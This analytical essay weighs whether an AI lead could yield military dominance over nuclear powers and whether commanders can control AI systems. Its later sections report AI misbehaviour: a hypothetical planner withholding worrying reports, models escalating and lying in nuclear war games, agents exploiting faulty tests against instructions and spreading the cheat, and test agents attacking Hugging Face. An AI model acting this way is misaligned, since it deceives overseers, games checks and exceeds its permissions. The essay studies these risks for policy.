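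*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) uses the aircraft carrier as an example of how militaries can use the same technology differently. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. Because that navy was the best in the world at using battleships, it first saw the carrier as a way to supply them with spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed war at sea.

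Horowitz sees AI as closer to the combustion engine than to any one weapon. If military AI resembles commercial AI, it should spread quickly and give nobody a long lead. If it depends on secret military research, or on computing power that few can afford, the first countries to develop it could keep their advantage. Training the best models is expensive, which favours the rich, although free Chinese models help everyone else. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while bureaucracy and budget rules hold their government back, and that China may make them later but adopt the results faster.

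Believers in superintelligence can reply that this theory describes organisations run by people. A superintelligent machine could write the manuals, reorganise the staff and run simulations to work out how best to use a carrier. It could supply the imagination that the Royal Navy lacked. But this would work only if admirals took its advice, and those whose careers depend on the old ships may not want to until they have lost a battle.

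### What the drone war in Ukraine rewarded

Ukraine is the best recent test of these ideas, because both armies had to adopt a new technology while fighting. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* treats Russia's 2022 invasion as an example of how a crisis can speed up military change that would have been slow under peacetime planning.

Much of the new weapons' value came from being cheap. Small drones costing hundreds of dollars have destroyed tanks costing millions. Suppose a $500 drone hits its target one time in ten, so that each hit costs $5,000. A smarter drone that hits three times in ten is better value at $1,000, but no better at $1,500. If the factory can make only a fifth as many of the smarter drones, the army scores fewer hits with them, whatever they cost.

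No drone design stayed effective for long. Each side jammed the other's radio links, so engineers changed frequencies, and then built drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. Troops hung nets over roads to catch the drones. Software that steers a drone through its last few hundred metres also counters jamming. AI therefore entered the war as one of several countermeasures, and for some missions a fibre-optic cable served the same purpose.

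This made quick learning very valuable. Ukraine's government-backed defence accelerator, Brave1, invites foreign companies to test their weapons at the front. According to Sullivan, its head says that companies don't have to wait months for permits and that they get feedback from soldiers and engineers almost at once. Sullivan objects that Ukrainians suffer the consequences when a test fails. A laboratory with far better AI but no access to the front would lack that feedback.

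Numbers still matter in war. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (2025) that quantity generally determines which side is more likely to win, and that Russia will probably always have the advantage in numbers. But smaller armies with better training or plans have often won, as Israel did in 1967, and AI might supply better ideas.

The case is seriously limited because neither army was decades ahead of the other, so it can't show what a lead like the one in the Gulf War of 1991 would do. A machine that could design a new countermeasure overnight would also be very good at the kind of adaptation this war rewarded, but it would still need parts, a factory and someone to report whether the new drone got through.

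Better technology also doesn't determine how much a country will sacrifice to win. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban for twenty years, but left Afghanistan in 2021 with the Taliban back in power. A superintelligence might make such a war cheaper and so easier to continue, but voters could still decide that the war wasn't worth fighting.

### Betting on the race, or waiting for it to end

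In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that no government can justifiably be confident of winning an AI race, because experts disagree about what present systems can do and governments don't know what their rivals have built or stolen. In 2023, for example, Americans discovered that a Chinese hacking operation, Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical US infrastructure for years. He adds that weapons surprise the people who build them, as tanks, strategic bombing and small drones did, and that an AI-run war might involve tactics nobody has seen.

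Drexler admits that one side could eventually become strong enough to dominate, and that this might become clear to everyone. But the losing side might then take extreme measures, such as a high-altitude nuclear explosion to wreck data centres without directly killing people. He would rather states used the period of uncertainty to build ways of checking on each other and then shifted towards defensive weapons. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* goes further and says that neither America nor China can achieve true technological dominance.

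Uncertainty is a strong argument against staking everything on victory by neglecting safety and diplomacy, but a much weaker one against racing as insurance. A government that gives itself only a 30% chance of winning may still race if it thinks losing would be a disaster, and not knowing what its rival has can make it more frightened. Drexler answers that early co-operation on safety standards and verification requires little sacrifice and leaves a government free to compete. That seems right for standards, but inspections to verify compliance could expose secrets that a frightened government wants to keep.

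Richard Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under Bill Clinton, worries that governments will wait for AGI instead of acting now. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he called AI "spiky", meaning that it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. He doesn't expect AGI to come like the Messiah and sweep everything else away, and he thinks this expectation gives officials an excuse for doing little. He compares it to the way nuclear weapons led some people to think that strong conventional forces were no longer necessary, when those forces were still needed for all the conflicts in which nobody would use a nuclear bomb.

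His main example is software. AI can find flaws in a program for people who want to repair it and for people who want to break in. A country that repairs its systems before its enemies attack them gains a large but short-lived advantage. He thinks the Pentagon already knows this and needs to act rather than be warned.

Danzig's interviewer, Teddy Collins, who had worked at DeepMind and in the Biden White House, raised the natural objection that a ministry has only so many capable people, and those who automate today's paperwork aren't preparing for something far stranger. Danzig replied that building expertise and good relations with AI companies now is the best preparation for an uncertain future. This works for skills that are useful both now and later, such as securing computers. It works less well for a plan to shut down an AI that has escaped control, because such a plan has little use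 today and would be very hard to improvise. CNAS (2026) therefore urges the United States and its allies to prepare for a world that is moving toward AGI and may eventually have it.

### Does talk of a threat create the race?

Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when leaders persuade people to treat a political question as a threat to national survival. Governments can then defend secrecy, haste and large budgets more easily, and compromise looks like weakness. Critics say this has happened to superintelligence, and that each country's warnings about the other give both a reason to race.

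There is good evidence that the language of an AI race has affected American policy. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how Trump cancelled basic safety-reporting rules for AI companies soon after taking office, ordered officials to remove obstacles to AI a few days later, and within months had a plan for "Winning the Race". Transformer quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on what she calls an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Some people who use the argument believe it, while others want contracts or looser rules.

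The evidence that talk of a race has led China to race is much weaker. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* reports that China's AI plan of August 2025 puts adoption across the economy first, and that most experts don't think China is pursuing AGI. So far, such talk seems to have loosened US rules more than it has changed China's priorities.

People who call superintelligence a threat can reply that the danger doesn't depend on the word. If a machine could defeat a country's defences, avoiding the word would leave its government less prepared and no safer. Calling something a threat can also lead to negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals because they feared them. CNAS reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Trump has nonetheless refused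 to work with Xi on governing the technology.

If governments call all progress in AI a threat, even a rival's medical research or factory software becomes a reason for alarm. If they instead name particular dangers, such as AI that helps to design biological weapons or takes control of nuclear forces, they give their rivals something specific to discuss and keep the rest of the technology out of the dispute.

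## Whether a lead in AI could become a military lead that a nuclear power cannot answer

A lead in AI would matter most if it let a country defeat a nuclear power without suffering nuclear retaliation. For that to happen, the country's AI would have to speed up AI research a great deal. The country would also have to stay ahead long enough to turn better software into weapons, and those weapons would have to work against forces built to survive a surprise attack. The evidence on AI research has changed a lot since the summer of 2026, but most of the obstacles to disarming a nuclear rival are physical and have existed for decades.

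### When each improvement speeds up the next

Economists who study self-improving AI try to estimate *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort to date doubles. Efficiency means useful work per unit of computing power, so a doubling lets the same data centre run twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose AIs running on a fixed number of chips do all the research. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much work as the last, because the easy improvements come first. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes only about 0.8 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.7 times as much work as the last, so even with twice as many researchers it takes about 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

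The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. The last column compares the leader with a rival that starts the same process six months later.

| *r* | First four doublings, in months | Leader's gain after two years | Leader's advantage over the rival at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 | about 190 times | about 10 times |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 16 times | 2 times |
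| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | about 8 times | about 1.4 times |

With *r* at 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only about 29 months, however many doublings there are. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but software could improve a great deal first. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that progress can keep accelerating if the returns are above one and gradually slows if they are below it. The threshold matters militarily because it determines whether a rival can catch up. In all three cases, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's when the rival starts. That advantage grows if returns are above one, but the rival slowly catches up if they are below it.

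The starting speed matters too. AI software was already doubling in efficiency about every six months when Eth and Davidson (2025) wrote *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They guess that the doubling time might fall to a month or two once AI does all the research, because the computing power that trains a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 1.5, the whole series of doublings would take about five months. Even with *r* at 0.7, efficiency would grow about 180-fold in two years before progress became slow. So even a low *r*, which rules out a lasting explosion, could still allow a burst long enough to matter in an arms race.

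### Estimates of *r*

Published central estimates of *r* lie between 0.8 and 4, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Most have margins of error that include values both above and below one, so they can't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement to flawed data and models. For example, AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

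Tadepalli also finds it strange that the usual model assumes that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's best scientists. He therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, research ends up waiting for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding any AI researchers.

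An intelligence explosion needs a return above one on both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's main estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied his assumptions within the published ranges, both returns were above one in 49% of cases, though he warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

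An *r* of 1.07 would also mean a slow explosion. In the simple model above, with a first doubling of six months, the full series of doublings would take about 11 years, which would give a rival plenty of time to respond.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise on a common index of AI ability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9%, but thought it was rising. They published in September, before the most striking evidence from inside the companies came out.

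### Chips, experiments and crowds of agents

AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a day. A million AI researchers could propose a million experiments, but the company could still run only 100. It would presumably choose them better, though probably not ten thousand times better.

How much this matters depends on whether thought can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to the evidence and gets opposite answers. In one, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, and in the other it can't. Training time is another limit. If each new AI model takes three months to train, AI models can't improve one another every week. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power needed for both experiments and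 training runs, so these limits might ease as AI improves.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but does much less to help them solve harder ones, and the gains may stop altogether. He concedes that there is little experimental evidence. Many people credit a large group of agents with the recent Navier–Stokes proof, which is some evidence against him.

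In practice the supply of chips is growing. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. In November Epoch estimated that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, a pace it expects to slow. This growth could keep AI progress fast even if software alone can't sustain it, but it costs more and more money. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

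### What has happened inside the companies

The strongest evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

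The estimate has weaknesses. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public index and measure well-specified tasks. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could support more than one interpretation. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports the criticism that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, since a company also buys chips to run experiments and agents.

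Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress only doubled. They may have overestimated the model's help, or the speed of progress may depend on something other than their own work, such as experiments. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to stop further progress, but the gap between 12 and 2 suggests that something is already slowing it down.

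OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes more ordinary work. In October its agents finished an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

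The agents are also starting to contribute ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

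Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) expect something similar sooner in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. From METR's findings, they estimate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times what it was. Their models in August had implied less than a 4% chance of reaching that pace by November.

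Their forecast dates have changed a lot in a short time. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had moved his forecast for AI that could replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. The November change rests more on METR's report than on anything else, so it could partly reverse if outsiders see the redacted evidence and interpret it differently. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried about an intelligence explosion, wants far more and better evidence.

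Naam distrusts the benchmarks behind many such forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than in tests, and that the gap is growing. This is a good reason to doubt the shortest timelines. But OpenAI's success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks drawn from real work still rose to well over twice its earlier level in seven months.

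A doubled pace of research would not by itself give anyone dominance, so it matters how much faster research can get. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten or more. Shulman and Armstrong fear a lead of many weapons generations, which fits ten years of progress in one much better than three.

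### Staying ahead of a rival that can copy

American companies have the best released models, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of these on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Comparing released models may understate the American lead, because Anthropic's recent acceleration came from models it had not released. Chinese companies may also be keeping their best work private.

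A country that is behind in AI could close the gap much faster by theft than by research. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace the best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the finished model.

Running a stolen model still requires chips. Suppose China steals the leading model on the day the American explosion starts, but has only a fifth as much computing power. It can run a fifth as many AI researchers, so in the simple model its first doubling takes 30 months instead of six. If *r* is 1.5, the entire American series of doublings would have finished by then. To keep up, China would have to steal new models repeatedly or find more chips. The leader would probably need both secure laboratories and limits on chip sales, because they protect a lead in different ways.

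Even a large lead in AI research might not carry over to weapons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI software more efficient, from broad ones that are useful elsewhere, and think the narrow ones could advance quickly without the broad ones. A machine that trains excellent models could still have little information about how sound travels under the Arctic ice. Much of the data it would need is secret or doesn't exist yet, and collecting the missing data would require sending a ship.

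### Finding every missile

James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could make a disarming first strike reliable against a country that has prepared for one. Such a strike is enormously complex, nobody can test all of it in advance, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them.

The required success rate is also extremely high. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be only about 5%. To get that chance up to 95%, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98% per warhead. (This treats each warhead separately. In practice a single mistake, such as losing track of one submarine, could spare many warheads at once.)

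Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. A day after a sighting, a submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of ocean half the size of Germany. An attacker would have to follow every submarine continuously and be ready to sink them all at once. AI could pick out a faint engine noise that a human listener would miss, but only if a sensor was close enough to record it. Covering an ocean with sensors takes ships, cables and time, and the other side might notice and cut the cables. A country that keeps most of its submarines in port is much easier to disarm, although it can send more to sea if it fears an attack.

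AI might help more against missile launchers that move by road. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force's own survey of the war found no conclusive proof that they had destroyed any. If analysts need an hour to spot a launcher in a satellite photograph and a missile needs another half hour to reach it, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 60 kilometres away by then. If AI spotted the launcher at once, it could be only 20 kilometres away, and the area to search would be a ninth as large. That would still leave about 1,250 square kilometres, in which the launcher may have driven into a tunnel or parked beside an inflatable decoy. Armed drones already overhead would avoid the missile's half-hour flight, but they would have to survive over enemy territory.

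### Blocking the order or the warhead

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire the missiles instead of attacking the missiles themselves. Delaney points out that a country can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, so that ordinary hacking can't reach them. Some arrangements need hardly any network. For example, each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

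Spies might still get malicious software into an isolated system, as they did with the Stuxnet worm in Iran. But an attacker would have to know that the software would work at the critical moment against every route a launch order could take. If the defender discovered the software early, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming and fire first, or give its commanders more freedom to launch. A partly successful operation could therefore put the attacker in more danger than not attempting one.

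Missile defence would have to stop any warheads that survived. If ten were left and the defence had a 90% chance of stopping each one, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one got through. The United States has had only 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California for most of the past decade, far fewer than it would need against a large attack. An enemy can also add decoys, which cost much less than interceptors.

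A country that used AI to design better missile defences would still have to build them. If it needed 5,000 interceptors and its factories made 10 a month, production would take more than 40 years. If AI and robots doubled the production rate every six months, it would take a little over three years. Even at that exceptional pace, a rival six months behind in AI would have most of those three years to build decoys, cruise missiles and more submarines. It could also sabotage the factories or attack before the defence was ready.

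Delaney also considers tiny drones that would set off small explosions to block missile launchers, an idea similar to one of Aschenbrenner's. Delaney thinks such an attack would be unlikely to succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads available for retaliation.

Believers in superintelligence can reply that these objections concern known weapons. Physicists in 1930 could not have described an atomic bomb, and a machine that thinks far better than people might find a way nobody has imagined to detect submarines. Fearon's argument can't exclude this. But the attacker would have to risk its own cities on an untested invention. Simulations would help only as far as the attacker knew the enemy's forces, and the enemy tries to keep them secret. Few governments would take that gamble unless they thought the alternative was worse.

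But a nuclear arsenal doesn't protect everything its owner cares about. Suppose two nuclear powers fight over an island, and one has a ten-year lead in drones, missiles and electronic warfare. The leading power could sink the other's fleet without touching its nuclear forces. The loser could threaten to use nuclear weapons, but the threat would be hard to believe, since carrying it out would probably bring about the loser's own destruction. An AI lead is far more likely to win a limited war like this than to make a great power defenceless. Fearon accepts that AGI might bring huge economic and conventional military advantages, but argues that they wouldn't make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

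A frightened government might still strike first, and even a modest improvement in tracking submarines could lead it to if it overestimated what its rival had gained.

### Hacking and codebreaking

Cyber operations are probably the quickest way to turn better AI into power, because they require no factories or ships. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these attacks may have involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure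 around the world since at least October.

These attacks are better evidence of the spread of AI than of a lead in it. The British agency said that attackers had used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, and that their methods were faster and cheaper but not new. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. A government with a much better private model might find flaws that nobody else knew about, but its advantage would last only until its rival found and repaired them. If the rival's AI is six months behind and repairs take another six, the leader has about a year. In that time it could do great damage to power grids and military logistics, but it would still face the nuclear forces that hacking couldn't reach.

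Breaking codes could give a longer advantage, because a country that doesn't know its codes are broken has no reason to change them. I. J. Good saw this first-hand in the Second World War. Intelligence from broken German codes helped the Allies find U-boats in the Atlantic, largely because the U-boats reported by radio so often. Modern missile submarines seldom transmit, so reading their messages would reveal much less about where they are.

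On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes that governments are adopting because they expect it to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Under this attack, larger versions of the problems become harder much more slowly than designers would like. The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system.

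A panel of cryptographers says in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break the American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises governments to continue moving to the new codes. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that American officials urged a faster switch that week because of separate, unpublished discoveries about codes now in use, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

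AI can now make discoveries about the codes that states depend on, but nobody has shown that it can read a rival's military traffic. Anthropic published its results, which gives everyone time to respond. An intelligence agency that found a working attack would probably keep it secret, so public evidence can't show whether any government already has one. A one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, would still be mathematically unbreakable if both sides handled it properly, and a submarine can carry such keys from port.

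### What the full chain requires

For a lead in AI to become a military lead that a nuclear power cannot answer, AI research would first have to become many times faster, which probably requires AI to acquire the judgment it still lacks. The gains in AI software would then have to carry over to weapons. The leading country would have to prevent its rival from getting its models and chips, and build the necessary hardware before the rival could copy it, counter it or attack. Finally, the weapons would have to stop almost every warhead the first time they were used in war, and the leading country's government would have to be sure of this in advance.

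If each of these five steps had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. At 80% each, it would have about a 33% chance. These figures are only illustrations, but modest differences in confidence change the answer a lot. The steps are also connected. An explosion that packed decades of research into a year would make new weapons more likely and leave a rival less time to copy them, so someone who expects a very fast explosion can reasonably be more confident about the later steps.

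The last step looks the weakest, because faster research doesn't by itself put a sensor near every submarine or a working interceptor in front of every missile. The research step is much more plausible than it was a year ago. A government could therefore reasonably expect AI to bring large advantages in espionage, cyber operations and limited wars within a few years, and still assume in its planning that its main rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

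## Whether commanders can keep control of systems that outthink them

Even a government that trusts its nuclear deterrent has to decide how far to trust its own AI systems. Commanders can lose control of an AI system by approving advice they can't assess, by choosing to delegate decisions to it, or by relying on it when its goals differ from theirs.

Suppose a planning system advises a general to land troops at a minor port instead of the main one. The advice is based on thousands of intercepted messages, and she signs the order although she couldn't spot a mistake in the plan if there were one. She might also put software in charge of air defence along the whole coast overnight, knowing that she won't see its individual decisions. Or the planning system might have learned in training to produce plans that generals approve, whether or not the plans work, and so leave out reports that would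 worry her.

The earlier views depend on different parts of the control problem. People who expect combat to become too fast for human judgment worry about delegation, which could happen even if every machine were perfectly obedient. Human-machine teams work only if people can assess the machine's output. People who fear that machines will become the adversary assume a system whose goals differ from its commanders', while anyone who wants to win a race to superintelligence has to assume that the winner won't build such a system. Sceptics about runaway progress can set that danger aside for now, but users could still approve software's work blindly if it were better than them at just one job. A preventive war could start even if both sides had perfect control of their machines.

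A general who can't judge a system's advice has little reason to reject it. Suppose she and the system disagree about 100 plans, and the system is right about 90 of them. If she can't tell which ten are bad, vetoing 20 at random would on average block 18 good plans and two bad ones. She does best by approving everything, but then her approval is no check on the system.

Commanders can sometimes keep control of a system that outthinks them, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. An officer who could never have worked out a schedule for 400 lorries can still check that it doesn't require any lorry to be in two places at once. She has no comparable way to check that the enemy will fall for a feint.

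### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, act as governments to see what AI might recommend in a crisis. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight invented nations for 14 days. Every day, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no crisis. Each model played each scenario ten times.

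The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. No model's average score fell significantly over the two weeks in any scenario. In the scenario that began without a crisis, GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took nuclear action. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took it at most about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. That training evidently made a large difference, but Rivera and colleagues warn that people can undo it fairly easily.

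Those models are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. He ran 21 games, six for each pairing and one for each model against itself. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they would do, and were free to lie. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more drastic one to imitate an accident.

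At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened a full strategic attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model picked any of them in 329 turns, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

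For a commander, GPT-5.2 may be the most worrying of the three because its behaviour changed so much. In games without a deadline it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline it used them in every game and won six out of eight. A ministry that had tested it only in open-ended exercises would have thought it too timid, and would have found out otherwise in a real crisis with time running out. (Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate its effect from the rest of the story.)

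Even the language of the instructions can affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country in a board game that could win at once by destroying a defenceless opponent with nuclear weapons. When the country was certain to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. The game is weak evidence of how willing models are to start a nuclear war, because the instructions were to win and never mentioned civilians. But two allies who asked the same model the same question in different languages could get opposite advice without knowing why.

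The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more restraint. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. The answers were inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

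These results are closer to Payne's than they look. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn, so a typical game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of his games. Payne's models played leaders with assigned personalities in a contest that one side had to win, and some scenarios included a warning that their opportunity might never return.

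None of these studies can measure how likely AI is to cause a war. The models had no intelligence reports, allies or voters, and an army would give its own system different instructions and training. None of the three most recent studies gave human players the same choices, so they can't show whether people would have done better. The results are more useful as evidence about predictability. A commander who delegates decisions to a system needs to know what it will do in untested conditions, but chance and small changes in deadline or language altered what these models did. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no existing method can verify that an advanced model won't make catastrophic decisions to escalate.

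### Agents that learn to cheat from one another

Armies that delegate to AI are likely to use many agents working together, and a group can behave quite differently from its members. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. Code that properly solved the problem failed that test, so an agent could pass only by writing code to exploit the test, which the instructions forbade. Instead, it could report the fault.

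When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, where agents could see a record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents who later saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

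Catching cheats did not reliably stop other AI agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheats in the record still went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. This difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after a second. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time it saw a cheat accepted.

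All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Military work may offer fewer chances to trick a test, but it has many flawed measures of success, like the one that rewarded KGB officers for worthless reports. Suppose fifty agents manage repairs for an armoured division, and one finds that the system accepts a tank as ready if the form is complete. An army that had tested the agents one at a time would have little idea how fast the other forty-nine might learn the trick.

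An agent that cheats on a test is already putting a pass ahead of its orders, even though it isn't an enemy. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI test agents went further and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, and most carried on even though they often recognised that this was not part of their task, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee.

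### What the rules require

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. On most accounts, a person has such control if she understands what the weapon will do and what is in the area, can intervene in time to change the outcome, and will be held responsible for the result. She need not approve every shot if she has set tight limits on targets, area and time beforehand.

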